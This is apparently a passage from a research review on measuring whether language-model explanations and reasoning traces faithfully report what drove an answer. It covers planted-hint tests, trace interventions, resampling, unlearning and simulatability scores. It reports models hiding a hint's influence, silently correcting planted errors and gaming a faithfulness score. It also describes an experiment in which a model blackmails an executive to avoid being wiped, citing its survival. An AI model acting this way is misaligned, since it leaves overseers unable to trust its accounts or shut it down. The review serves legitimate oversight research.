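An explainer with *h* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.2 scores 0.60 if half of the edits are influential. On one of their tasks, only 1.4% of random insertions changed the answer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and at that rate the same explainer would score 0.17. Correlations from different sets of edits are therefore not comparable. When influential edits are this rare, the correlation also favors short explanations, because mentioning an unimportant word lowers the score more than missing an important one does.

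Their remedy is to request explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot *h* against *a* for each. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect, regardless of how rare influential edits are. Larger models within a family scored higher on this measure, and all the measures rose with accuracy. However, the tasks were common-sense questions, and readers would seldom object to the real reason for an answer to such questions.

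An explainer could still raise its correlation score by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, since every inserted word in these tests is one or the other. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses agreement between influence and mention as a training reward, which makes such tricks a practical concern. Testers can make them less useful by varying the kind of edit.

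Matton and colleagues score whole concepts instead of words. Their causal concept effect measures how far the solver's distribution of answers *Y* moves when a concept *C* takes another value:

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over the alternative values *c*′ of D(*P*(*Y* | *x* with *c*′) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *x*))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. For the exam note, with all answers other than B grouped together, D is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. If no explanation mentions the note, its EE is 0. A question's score is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

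This score averaged 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on 50 responses to each version of 30 medical exam questions. The 90% intervals are too wide to rank the models (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.18 to 0.77). Results for individual concepts are more informative. On a question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A reviewer could then check how the solver treats mental state in other cases.

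### Planted hints

Most of what researchers know about omissions comes from adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features swayed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them.

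Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the design to reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. According to Young's summary, they put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it. These rates of acknowledgment are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that non-reasoning models mention cues considerably less often.

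Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened in 10,276 of the cases with a text hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. This difference isn't evidence that traces have improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a different standard for acknowledgment, and may have tested a different version of the model.

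Young ran each version only once, so some of the switches in the data may be due to chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model first answers correctly and by making them open-ended, so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. A second run without the hint would measure the rate of chance switches directly.

Closed models also follow wrong hints, often without acknowledging them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a wrong hint in a medical question changed the answer to the hinted one in 77% of cases for Claude, 72% for ChatGPT and 82% for Gemini. Claude acknowledged the hint about half of the time, and the other two almost never did.

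The exam note differs from most of these hints because it points to the right answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, tests that use wrong hints overestimate how often an account would mention a note like the professor's.

The largest recent test uses hints about the user instead of hints about the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions without a settled answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They added a cue indicating, for example, that the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a retrieved email,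 and either stated the user's preference or left the model to infer it. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue, and counted a trace as disclosing the cue's influence only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer. One judge saw only the trace and another saw only the answer, so neither verdict could influence the other.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than through a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. As a share of all cued cases, answers that followed the preference without the trace reporting it were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with user messages. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. If a solver uses tools, a good result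 on hints in the user's message may therefore overstate how well its explainer does.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested features that could occur in real applications. When Claude Sonnet 4 made loan decisions, adding a sentence that said the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The researchers call a feature unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions, and restating the feature doesn't count as citing it. They used 2,500 loan applications; 20 runs would be far too few to detect an effect this small.

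These studies examine text that the solver itself wrote, and a separate explainer adds another point at which mention of a hint can be lost. By a rough keyword count, hint-related words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces in Young's data but in only 28.6% of the final answers. The prompt asked for a choice of option, so many of those answers may not have needed any discussion. An explainer that works from the final answer would miss most of the hints. By contrast, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which classifiers trained on activations predicted hint use before the model had written anything.

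### What counts as a mention

The result of a planted-hint test can depend heavily on who grades it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A list of text patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases without a match raised this to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%. The difference was largest for the kind of hint in the exam case:

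| Hint | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of grader also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude. The patterns accept any mention of a professor, whereas Claude had instructions to accept only traces that relied on the hint. A trace that reads "A professor favours B, and counting the ions confirms it" would pass the patterns but might fail with Claude. Young did not compare the graders with human labels, so it is unknown which is more accurate.

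A tester should therefore fix the standard in advance, use at least two graders, label a sample by hand, and report the range of results. The stricter standard is usually better for oversight, because a reviewer can already see the note in the prompt and needs to know whether it affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that leaves out the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, because any short explanation has to leave things out. If such traces are only incomplete, sampling more of them should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. Let *n* be the number of sampled traces that switch to the hinted answer and *c* the number of those that mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* traces drawn from the *n* mentions it is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C counts combinations. With a professor's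 hint and 16 traces, this chance was close to 0.9 for the small model Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for two Llama models. Extra samples hardly raised it for hints in metadata or in marked options.

This objection is a good reason not to call every omission a false statement. But it doesn't excuse the exam account, because a reviewer normally reads one account rather than 16, and an account that omits what decided the answer is as misleading as a false one. To address the objection, the tester can collect several accounts per answer and report how often they mention the feature.

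### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit may affect the solver because it makes the input strange rather than because it changes the meaning. Random insertions, for example, produce sentences that no user would write. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that an inserted word may shift the model's attention to another part of the input. They reply that the explanation should still mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer. This is a reasonable way to judge whether an explanation omits something, but it doesn't show how the word changed the answer.

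Better edits reduce the problem. Siegel and colleagues (2025) kept only the 5% of insertions that a language model rated most natural. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has a language model write the insertions, 20 for each input. Arcuschin and colleagues use another model to discard features whose edits also change something else, though some odd combinations get through, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues search existing datasets instead of rewriting inputs. They find pairs of real records, such as two patients, that differ in at most two features, and use them to test how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

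Changing one feature at a time can also miss influences that each lead to the same answer. Suppose a different solver knows the chemistry but always defers to professors. Deleting the note has no effect, since the chemistry also leads to B. Moving calcium chloride to option C while leaving the note has no effect either, since the solver follows the note. A tester would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the answer. The solver picks C only when both edits are made at once. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several together. The number of combinations grows quickly, so a tester can cover only the pairs that seem most likely to interact.

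### Solvers that ignore the hint

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests have a "vanishing signal problem". As models improve, wrong hints mislead them less often, which leaves fewer cases in which an account could omit a hint's influence. If a solver ignores every hint, the test will find no omissions even if the explainer is poor.

Hints still changed solvers' answers in the 2026 studies. In Young's experiment, between 20% and 45% of hints did so, depending on the model, and the most and least susceptible models had similar accuracy without hints (84.6% and 86.8%). But those models are weaker than the best current ones, and a tester will learn little about any strong solver from an easy question with an absurd hint. Testers can instead use decisions without a single right answer, as Gema and colleagues and Arcuschin and colleagues do, because a more capable solver can still be swayed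 on these. They can also record the solver's probabilities, which may change even if its answer doesn't. They should report how many edits had an effect alongside the rate of mentions, because an explainer that mentions 3 out of 3 influential hints has passed a far weaker test than one that mentions 60 out of 60.

Even an explainer that reports the edited feature in 60 out of 60 tests could still omit it in nearly 5% of edits of the same kind. If the explainer also leaves out features that had no effect, the tester can conclude that it reports the edited features correctly on inputs like the ones tested. The result doesn't extend to features that nobody edited or to cues that reach the solver in another way. It also doesn't confirm the steps in the account, such as counting ions.

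## Changing the solver's written reasoning

A trace intervention can test whether counting ions led the solver to B. The tester edits the sentence about ions in the trace, lets the solver continue, and compares how often the answer changes with how often it changes when the solver continues from the unedited sentence. The tester should also edit some steps that the account leaves out or treats as minor, because otherwise an explainer could pass by calling every step decisive.

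### Four edits from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried four ways of editing a model's written reasoning that later studies still use. The model, a 175-billion-parameter chat model, answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions and wrote 100 reasoning traces per question, averaging four sentences each.

The simplest edit is to cut the trace short. The researchers deleted everything after a given sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. They then plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the trace was left. The area over this curve is 0 if cutting never changes the answer, and it grows as the model relies more on its later sentences.

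In one experiment, another model rewrote one sentence of the solver's reasoning to include a mistake, and the solver continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The solver originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edit changed the answer, but not to the value it implied. A tester should therefore choose errors that lead to a particular wrong option and count how often the solver picks it.

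| Questions | Area over the curve, cutting short | Area over the curve, inserted mistake | Change in accuracy from writing a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The solver relied on its trace most in algebra, where it scored only 28% without one. It hardly used the trace for easy science questions, which it got right 96% of the time either way. On HellaSwag, the trace changed answers and made them worse on average, so a step can influence the answer without being good reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large model did. To learn something from trace edits, a tester should pick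 questions that the solver gets wrong without a trace.

The other two edits test whether the trace helps in a way that readers can't see. A solver could hide information in its choice of words, or it could use the extra text only as time to compute. Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the traces without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed about the same. They also replaced the traces with rows of dots, and accuracy was no better than with no trace. Both results suggest the model used the meaning of its text, at least on these questions.

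Lanham and colleagues wrote that none of their tests is conclusive alone. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) nevertheless uses filler to judge individual reasoning traces. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the later steps, the paper counts those steps as unfaithful. That conclusion is too strong, because the solver may have more than one way of reaching the same answer.

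### Errors that the solver notices

Newer reasoning models write much longer traces and often check their own work, so a planted error may not last. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They put the argument at the start of the trace of 12 open models, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. A model passes on a problem if three conditions hold:

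- in the original run, its reasoning and its answer agree;
- in the edited run they also agree, or the model says what was wrong before it changes course;
- its new reasoning or its new answer differs from the original.

The researchers kept only problems on which the flawed argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on the second condition. Often a model corrected the error silently, so its answer no longer followed from the text before it. Pass rates were 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. Training for accuracy seems to make failures more common. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B.

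The third condition makes these figures hard to interpret. A solver passes if it follows the planted argument to the wrong answer, but fails if it openly rejects the argument and returns to its first answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. The score therefore partly measures how easily a solver is misled, and some of the failures in mathematics may be solvers correctly catching an error.

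Recording how the solver recovers is more informative. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in traces that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B had written for math word problems. They read the continuations by hand and separated open recoveries, in which the model pointed out the error, from silent ones. All three models recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. The extra recoveries were open for GPT-4 but mostly silent for the other two. GPT-4 recovered least often when the researchers had changed both a number and its later repetition. Small, consistent errors are therefore the most likely to go uncorrected.

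Silent repairs may be rarer in unedited traces. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search that found none, except when the model had probably seen the question in training.

### Letting the solver write the replacement

A sentence from another author may not fit the solver's trace. Resampling avoids this problem because the solver writes the new text itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence *S* and had the model write the rest 100 times. They compared the resulting answers, *A*′, with the answers *A* from 100 continuations that kept *S*. If *T* is the sentence that the model writes in place of *S*, then

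importance(*S*) = D(*p*(*A*′ | *T* differs in meaning from *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*)),

where D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The condition on *T* matters because the model often just rewords the sentence that the tester removed.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing one takes about 14,400 continuations. Calculations moved the answer most when the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, but plans and changes of mind mattered more when it could continue reasoning, since the calculations tended to follow from them. An account that describes a calculation as decisive could therefore do well when the tester cuts the trace short but badly under resampling, because the solver needed the calculation but would have written it anyway.

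A solver can also bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) count how many rounds of resampling it takes before an idea stops reappearing. They then measure its importance only in continuations where it never returns. In their main scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. The researchers studied traces that ended in blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing after one to four rounds, and the outcome barely changed without them (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

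An explainer that read such a trace would probably report that the model blackmailed the executive to survive. That would summarize the trace correctly, but the stated motive had almost no effect on the outcome. The result for plans is less certain. It relies on selecting continuations in which no blackmail plan returns, and these had already taken another course, so the selection probably exaggerates how much the original plan mattered.

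Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by people or other models hardly changed the rate of blackmail, but sentences the model itself produced at that point sometimes eliminated it. The model's own sentences may not have the larger effect in other tasks. In mathematics, they had no effect on the next few lines in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for handwritten ones.

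### Removing a step from the weights

All of these edits leave the solver's knowledge intact, so it can restore what the tester took out of the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the solver's weights instead of the text. They train the solver until one step of its own trace becomes less likely, then ask the question again and have it answer without a trace. If the answer changes, the solver was probably relying on the content of that step.

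Such training could also damage the solver's overall performance, so the method needs controls. The researchers checked that the step had become less probable, that the solver still gave the same answers to 20 other questions from the same set, and that its score on a broad exam stayed about the same. On average, 95% to 99.5% of the answers to those 20 questions did not change.

They tested four small models on four sets of questions. Removing a reasoning step changed between 22% and 71% of the answers, depending on the model and the question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, removing a step changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did. For Llama-3-8B on hard science questions, removing a step changed 40% of the answers and inserting a mistake changed 16%. Inserting mistakes can therefore miss much of what a solver relies on. People were also poor judges of which steps mattered.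 Their ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of removing it.

The method works only if the solver gives the same answer with and without a trace, which excludes problems too hard to solve without one. It also requires access to the weights and a separate round of training for every step.

### Two changed answers in twenty

Suppose the tester edits the sentence in the exam trace that corresponds to step 2, so that sodium chloride now releases three ions and calcium chloride two. The account treats this step as decisive, so it predicts that the solver will switch to C. The solver continues from the edited sentence 20 times and answers B in 18 runs and C in 2. With the original sentence in place, it answers B in 19 of 20 runs. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

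The edit made a difference of one run, which could easily be chance. The 95% interval for 2 changes in 20 runs is about 1% to 32%, so even at the upper end most answers would stay the same after the edit. The written sentence did not decide the answer in most runs, and the account is wrong if it means that the sentence did. But the solver may still have counted ions, and the tester should check four other explanations before calling the step idle.

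The solver may have corrected the error, which the tester can check by reading the 18 continuations that ended in B. If many of them contain the statement that calcium chloride releases three ions, the solver restored the step and may well depend on it. The tester could then resample until the idea of counting ions stays out of the trace, and see whether the answer changes.

Alternatively, the solver may have settled on B before it wrote the sentence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the correct answer in the activations of nine open models after each step of their traces. On average, the activations and the text agreed on only 62% of steps about whether the model had reached the answer. In the most common kind of mismatch, the signal in the activations had stopped changing while the trace continued. Replacing the text of such steps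 left accuracy essentially unchanged. A study cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that corrupting a step stops having any effect about 70% to 85% of the way through a trace. The tester can check for this in the exam case by cutting the trace just before step 2 and asking for the answer. If the solver already answers B, the sentence did not determine its choice.

The solver may also have several ways to reach B. It might recall that calcium chloride melts ice at lower temperatures than table salt, or it might follow the professor's note. If the tester edits only one of these, the solver can still reach B the other way, so the tester should delete the note and repeat the edit.

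A related check is to copy the trace into a prompt without the note. Macar and colleagues did this for 40 exam questions with a professor's hint, using traces that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. The more of a trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence caused the effect. The hint had influenced the reasoning throughout. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. Because the written steps do affect the answer in such cases, an account that summarizes them could pass every trace intervention and still omit the hint's influence on what the solver wrote.

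Finally, the solver may react differently to edited text than to its own. It may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit, which makes the step look less important than it was. It may also accept a false statement because it is there, which makes the step look more important. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, estimated the second bias with chains of lookups among made-up words, which a model can't know in advance. When they edited a step in the text, Qwen3-4B switched to the answer that the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the activations at that step, it did so in 76.9%. The gap was largest, at 20 points, on the shortest chains. Some of the gap may be due to the replacement method, since even replacing the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

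Tutek and colleagues treat their own rates as a lower bound for similar reasons. An unchanged answer may mean that the method missed the solver's real reasoning, or that the solver had another valid way to reach the answer.

A changed answer is stronger evidence. If 18 of the 20 runs had switched to C, and the control runs had not, the tester could conclude that the solver used the sentence. But an explainer could easily get this result by citing the end of the trace. Changing "so the answer is B" to "so the answer is C" will nearly always change the answer, even though that line only repeats the conclusion of the earlier steps. The tester should therefore exclude lines that state the answer.

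### Planting an error for the explainer

Trace interventions establish whether a step mattered to the solver. A separate explainer, however, may have solved the problem itself and not based its account on the trace at all. To check for this, the tester plants an error in the trace, gives the edited trace to the explainer instead of the solver, and sees what happens to the error in the account.

For the exam question, the tester could swap the ion counts of the two salts, leave the final answer as B, and sort the accounts as follows:

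| What the account says | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| The solver chose B because calcium chloride releases two ions | It carries the error |
| The trace gives the wrong ion counts, so they do not support B | It reports the error |
| The solver chose B because calcium chloride releases three ions | It repairs the error silently |
| The solver chose B because calcium chloride works best on icy roads | It contains a fresh solution |

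In the first two cases, the explainer has evidently used the trace. The second is more helpful to a reviewer because it shows that the written reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. A silent repair is the worst result for oversight because the account attributes sound reasoning to a solver whose trace contains a mistake. A fresh solution doesn't describe what the solver wrote, though it may be good chemistry.

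As with edits to the question, the tester should repeat the runs and mix in some unedited traces. Some edits should also be harmless, such as changing the order in which the trace considers the options. These edits don't need correcting, so if the explainer's account covers that part of the trace but doesn't reflect the edit, the explainer probably wasn't following the trace closely. Grading may take a lot of work. Yee and colleagues tried to build an automatic grader for open and silent recoveries, but they could not make it accurate enough, so they read the responses by hand.

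Kim and Lee did not run this test on their translator. Its reward gives some reason to expect that it will silently repair errors when the solver's answer is right, since a corrected step will usually convince the verifier more than a wrong one. The recovery rates of Lanham, Yee, Han and their colleagues can't show whether it does, because in their experiments the solver itself continued from the edited trace.

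An explainer that copies the trace word for word will reproduce every error in it, so passing this test is evidence only that the account follows the trace. The tester still needs to intervene on the trace to find out whether the answer depended on the steps that the account reports.

### Solvers without a readable trace

Some solvers write no trace, and others write one that people can't follow. Many commercial providers don't let customers edit the trace. Han and colleagues tried to get around this restriction by supplying the flawed argument in the conversation, but the models often treated it as something the user had said.

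If the tester can edit a trace but can't read it, they can still cut it short or resample from any point. This can show roughly where the solver reached its answer, but it can't test the steps in the account, because nobody knows which part of the trace corresponds to which step.

Unlearning doesn't require a reasoning trace. Tutek and colleagues point out that their approach could be applied to other written explanations. A tester with access to the weights could therefore take the sentence about ions from the explainer's account, train the solver to assign it a lower probability, and ask the question again. Without access to the weights, the tester can still edit the question, or use the account to predict the solver's answers to new questions.

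## Using the account to predict the solver

Anyone who understands how a solver reaches its answers should be able to predict what it will answer next. Simulatability tests measure this by having a predictor, either a person or another model, read the account and forecast the solver's answers to other questions. The tester only needs to be able to ask the solver questions, and doesn't need its weights, activations or trace.

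### How the test developed

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two versions of the test, both taken by people. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and has to change the input so that the model would give a different output.

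Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made counterfactual simulation easier to score by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output. They also fixed several flaws in earlier studies. In some of those studies, people predicted the same outputs that the explanations described, so an explanation could reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal tested people on other inputs, and also measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. They balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs so that nobody could do well just by knowing the right answers. They also required a prediction every time, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few cases could get a high score.

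Thirty-two students made over 2,100 predictions about small classifiers for movie reviews and incomes. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which lists the most heavily weighted features, raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and a comparison with a typical example raised it by almost 10 points on edited inputs. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

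Recent studies of language models use a similar procedure:

1. Ask the solver a question, record its answer, and have the explainer write an account.
2. Choose related questions and record the solver's answers to them, ideally over several runs.
3. Give the predictor the original question, the solver's answer to it and one of the new questions, and ask what the solver will answer.
4. Ask again in a fresh session, this time with the account included.
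5. Compare the predictor's accuracy in steps 3 and 4.

The predictor has to forecast the solver's answer, including any mistakes, rather than work out the right one.

### Gain and normalized gain

Let *A*₀ be the predictor's accuracy without the account and *A*₁ its accuracy with it. The simulatability gain is the difference:

gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀

A gain of 6 points is more impressive if the predictor had little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

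NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If the account raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the account removed 30% of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means the predictor made no errors with the account, and a negative NSG means the account made the predictions worse. The score is unstable when the predictor does very well without help. For example, if it gets 98 of 100 questions right without the account, one more correct answer gives an NSG of 0.50.

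For the exam case, suppose the tester writes 100 variants of the chemistry question (these figures are invented again). The variants use different substances or a different order of options, and in 40 of them the professor's note favours an option other than the one with the most ions. The predictor forecasts the solver's answer correctly on 70 variants without the account and on 64 with it, so

NSG = (0.64 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = −0.20.

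Splitting the variants shows where the account went wrong:

| Variants | Right without the account | Right with the account | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note and ion count agree (60) | 48 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Note and ion count conflict (40) | 22 | 14 | −0.44 |
| All (100) | 70 | 64 | −0.20 |

The account leads to wrong predictions whenever the solver follows the professor instead of the ion count. A tester who had written only variants in which the professor and the ion count support the same answer would have passed the account.

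A drop of six in 100 could still be chance. How certain the result is depends on how many predictions the account changed. If it turned 4 wrong predictions into right ones and 10 right ones into wrong ones, the approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is

−0.06 ± 1.96 × √(14 − 6²/100) / 100 = −0.06 ± 0.07,

which includes zero. With 1,000 variants and the same rates, it would be −0.06 ± 0.02.

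### Answer leakage

An account can also help a predictor by giving away the answer. "The solver chose B because B is correct" makes the choice easy to predict but doesn't explain it. This problem is worst when the predictor has to predict the same answer that the account explains. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this setup and estimated that even explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and 97% for a task about pairs of sentences.

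Their leakage-adjusted score (LAS) treats accounts that leak the answer separately from those that don't. The predictor makes three attempts at each answer *i*. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if it is right when it has both the question and the account, *b*ᵢ be 1 if it is right with the question alone, and *k*ᵢ be 1 if it is right with the account alone. Each is otherwise 0. An account with *k*ᵢ = 1 counts as leaking. Then

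LAS₀ = average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over the answers with *k*ᵢ = 0,

LAS₁ = average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over the answers with *k*ᵢ = 1,

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose 80 of 100 accounts leak. With those accounts, the predictor gets all 80 answers right, compared with 60 from the questions alone, so LAS₁ is 0.25. With the other 20, it gets 8 right instead of 10, so LAS₀ is −0.10. The plain gain is 18 points, but the LAS is only 0.075, because the accounts that don't leak slightly lower the predictor's accuracy.

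On the common-sense questions, the adjustment reversed the ranking of one model's explanations and human explanations. The predictor forecast 92% of the model's answers correctly with the model's explanations and 90% with human ones, but the model's LAS was −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A weakness of LAS is that it weights the two groups equally whatever their sizes, so when 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%.

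The newer procedure mostly avoids the problem by asking the predictor about new questions and showing it the solver's original answer in both conditions. An account therefore can't raise the score just by repeating that answer. Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the predictor saw only the new question. Against this baseline, the smallest of the six Qwen 3 models they tested had the largest gain, although it had the smallest gain in the main test. That model gives the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so a predictor can learn a lot from seeing one answer, with or without an explanation.

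### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, brought counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation, and people or GPT-4 then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Let *C*\* be the set of follow-up questions for which it did, *h*(*x*′) the answer that the reader infers for question *x*′, and *o*(*x*′) the model's actual answer. Then

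precision = (1/|*C*\*|) × Σ 1[*h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)], summed over the questions in *C*\*,

generality = 1 − average of α(*x*′, *x*″) over pairs of different questions in *C*\*,

where α measures how similar two questions are, for example by the share of words they have in common. "Humans do not consume meat" bears on more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general.

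On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with human ratings of the explanations' plausibility, while the raters' correlation with one another was 0.39. Training an explainer to please readers would therefore not necessarily make it more useful for prediction.

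Precision is hard to interpret because it has no baseline. A predictor might have reached 80% from the model's first answer and common sense alone. The method also discards every question that the explanation doesn't help with, so an account that implies very little can still have perfect precision. Testers can partly correct for this by also reporting generality, which Chen and colleagues found was unrelated to precision.

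### Eighteen models on real records

Mayne and colleagues ran the test with and without explanations on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model explained its own answers. The questions had two possible answers and came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and driving dilemmas. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. In six of the datasets, the pairs were real records with at most two differences. The paired driving dilemmas involved the same kinds of people in a different arrangement. Five models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

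All 18 models' explanations helped. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%, as these examples show:

| Solver | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
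| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

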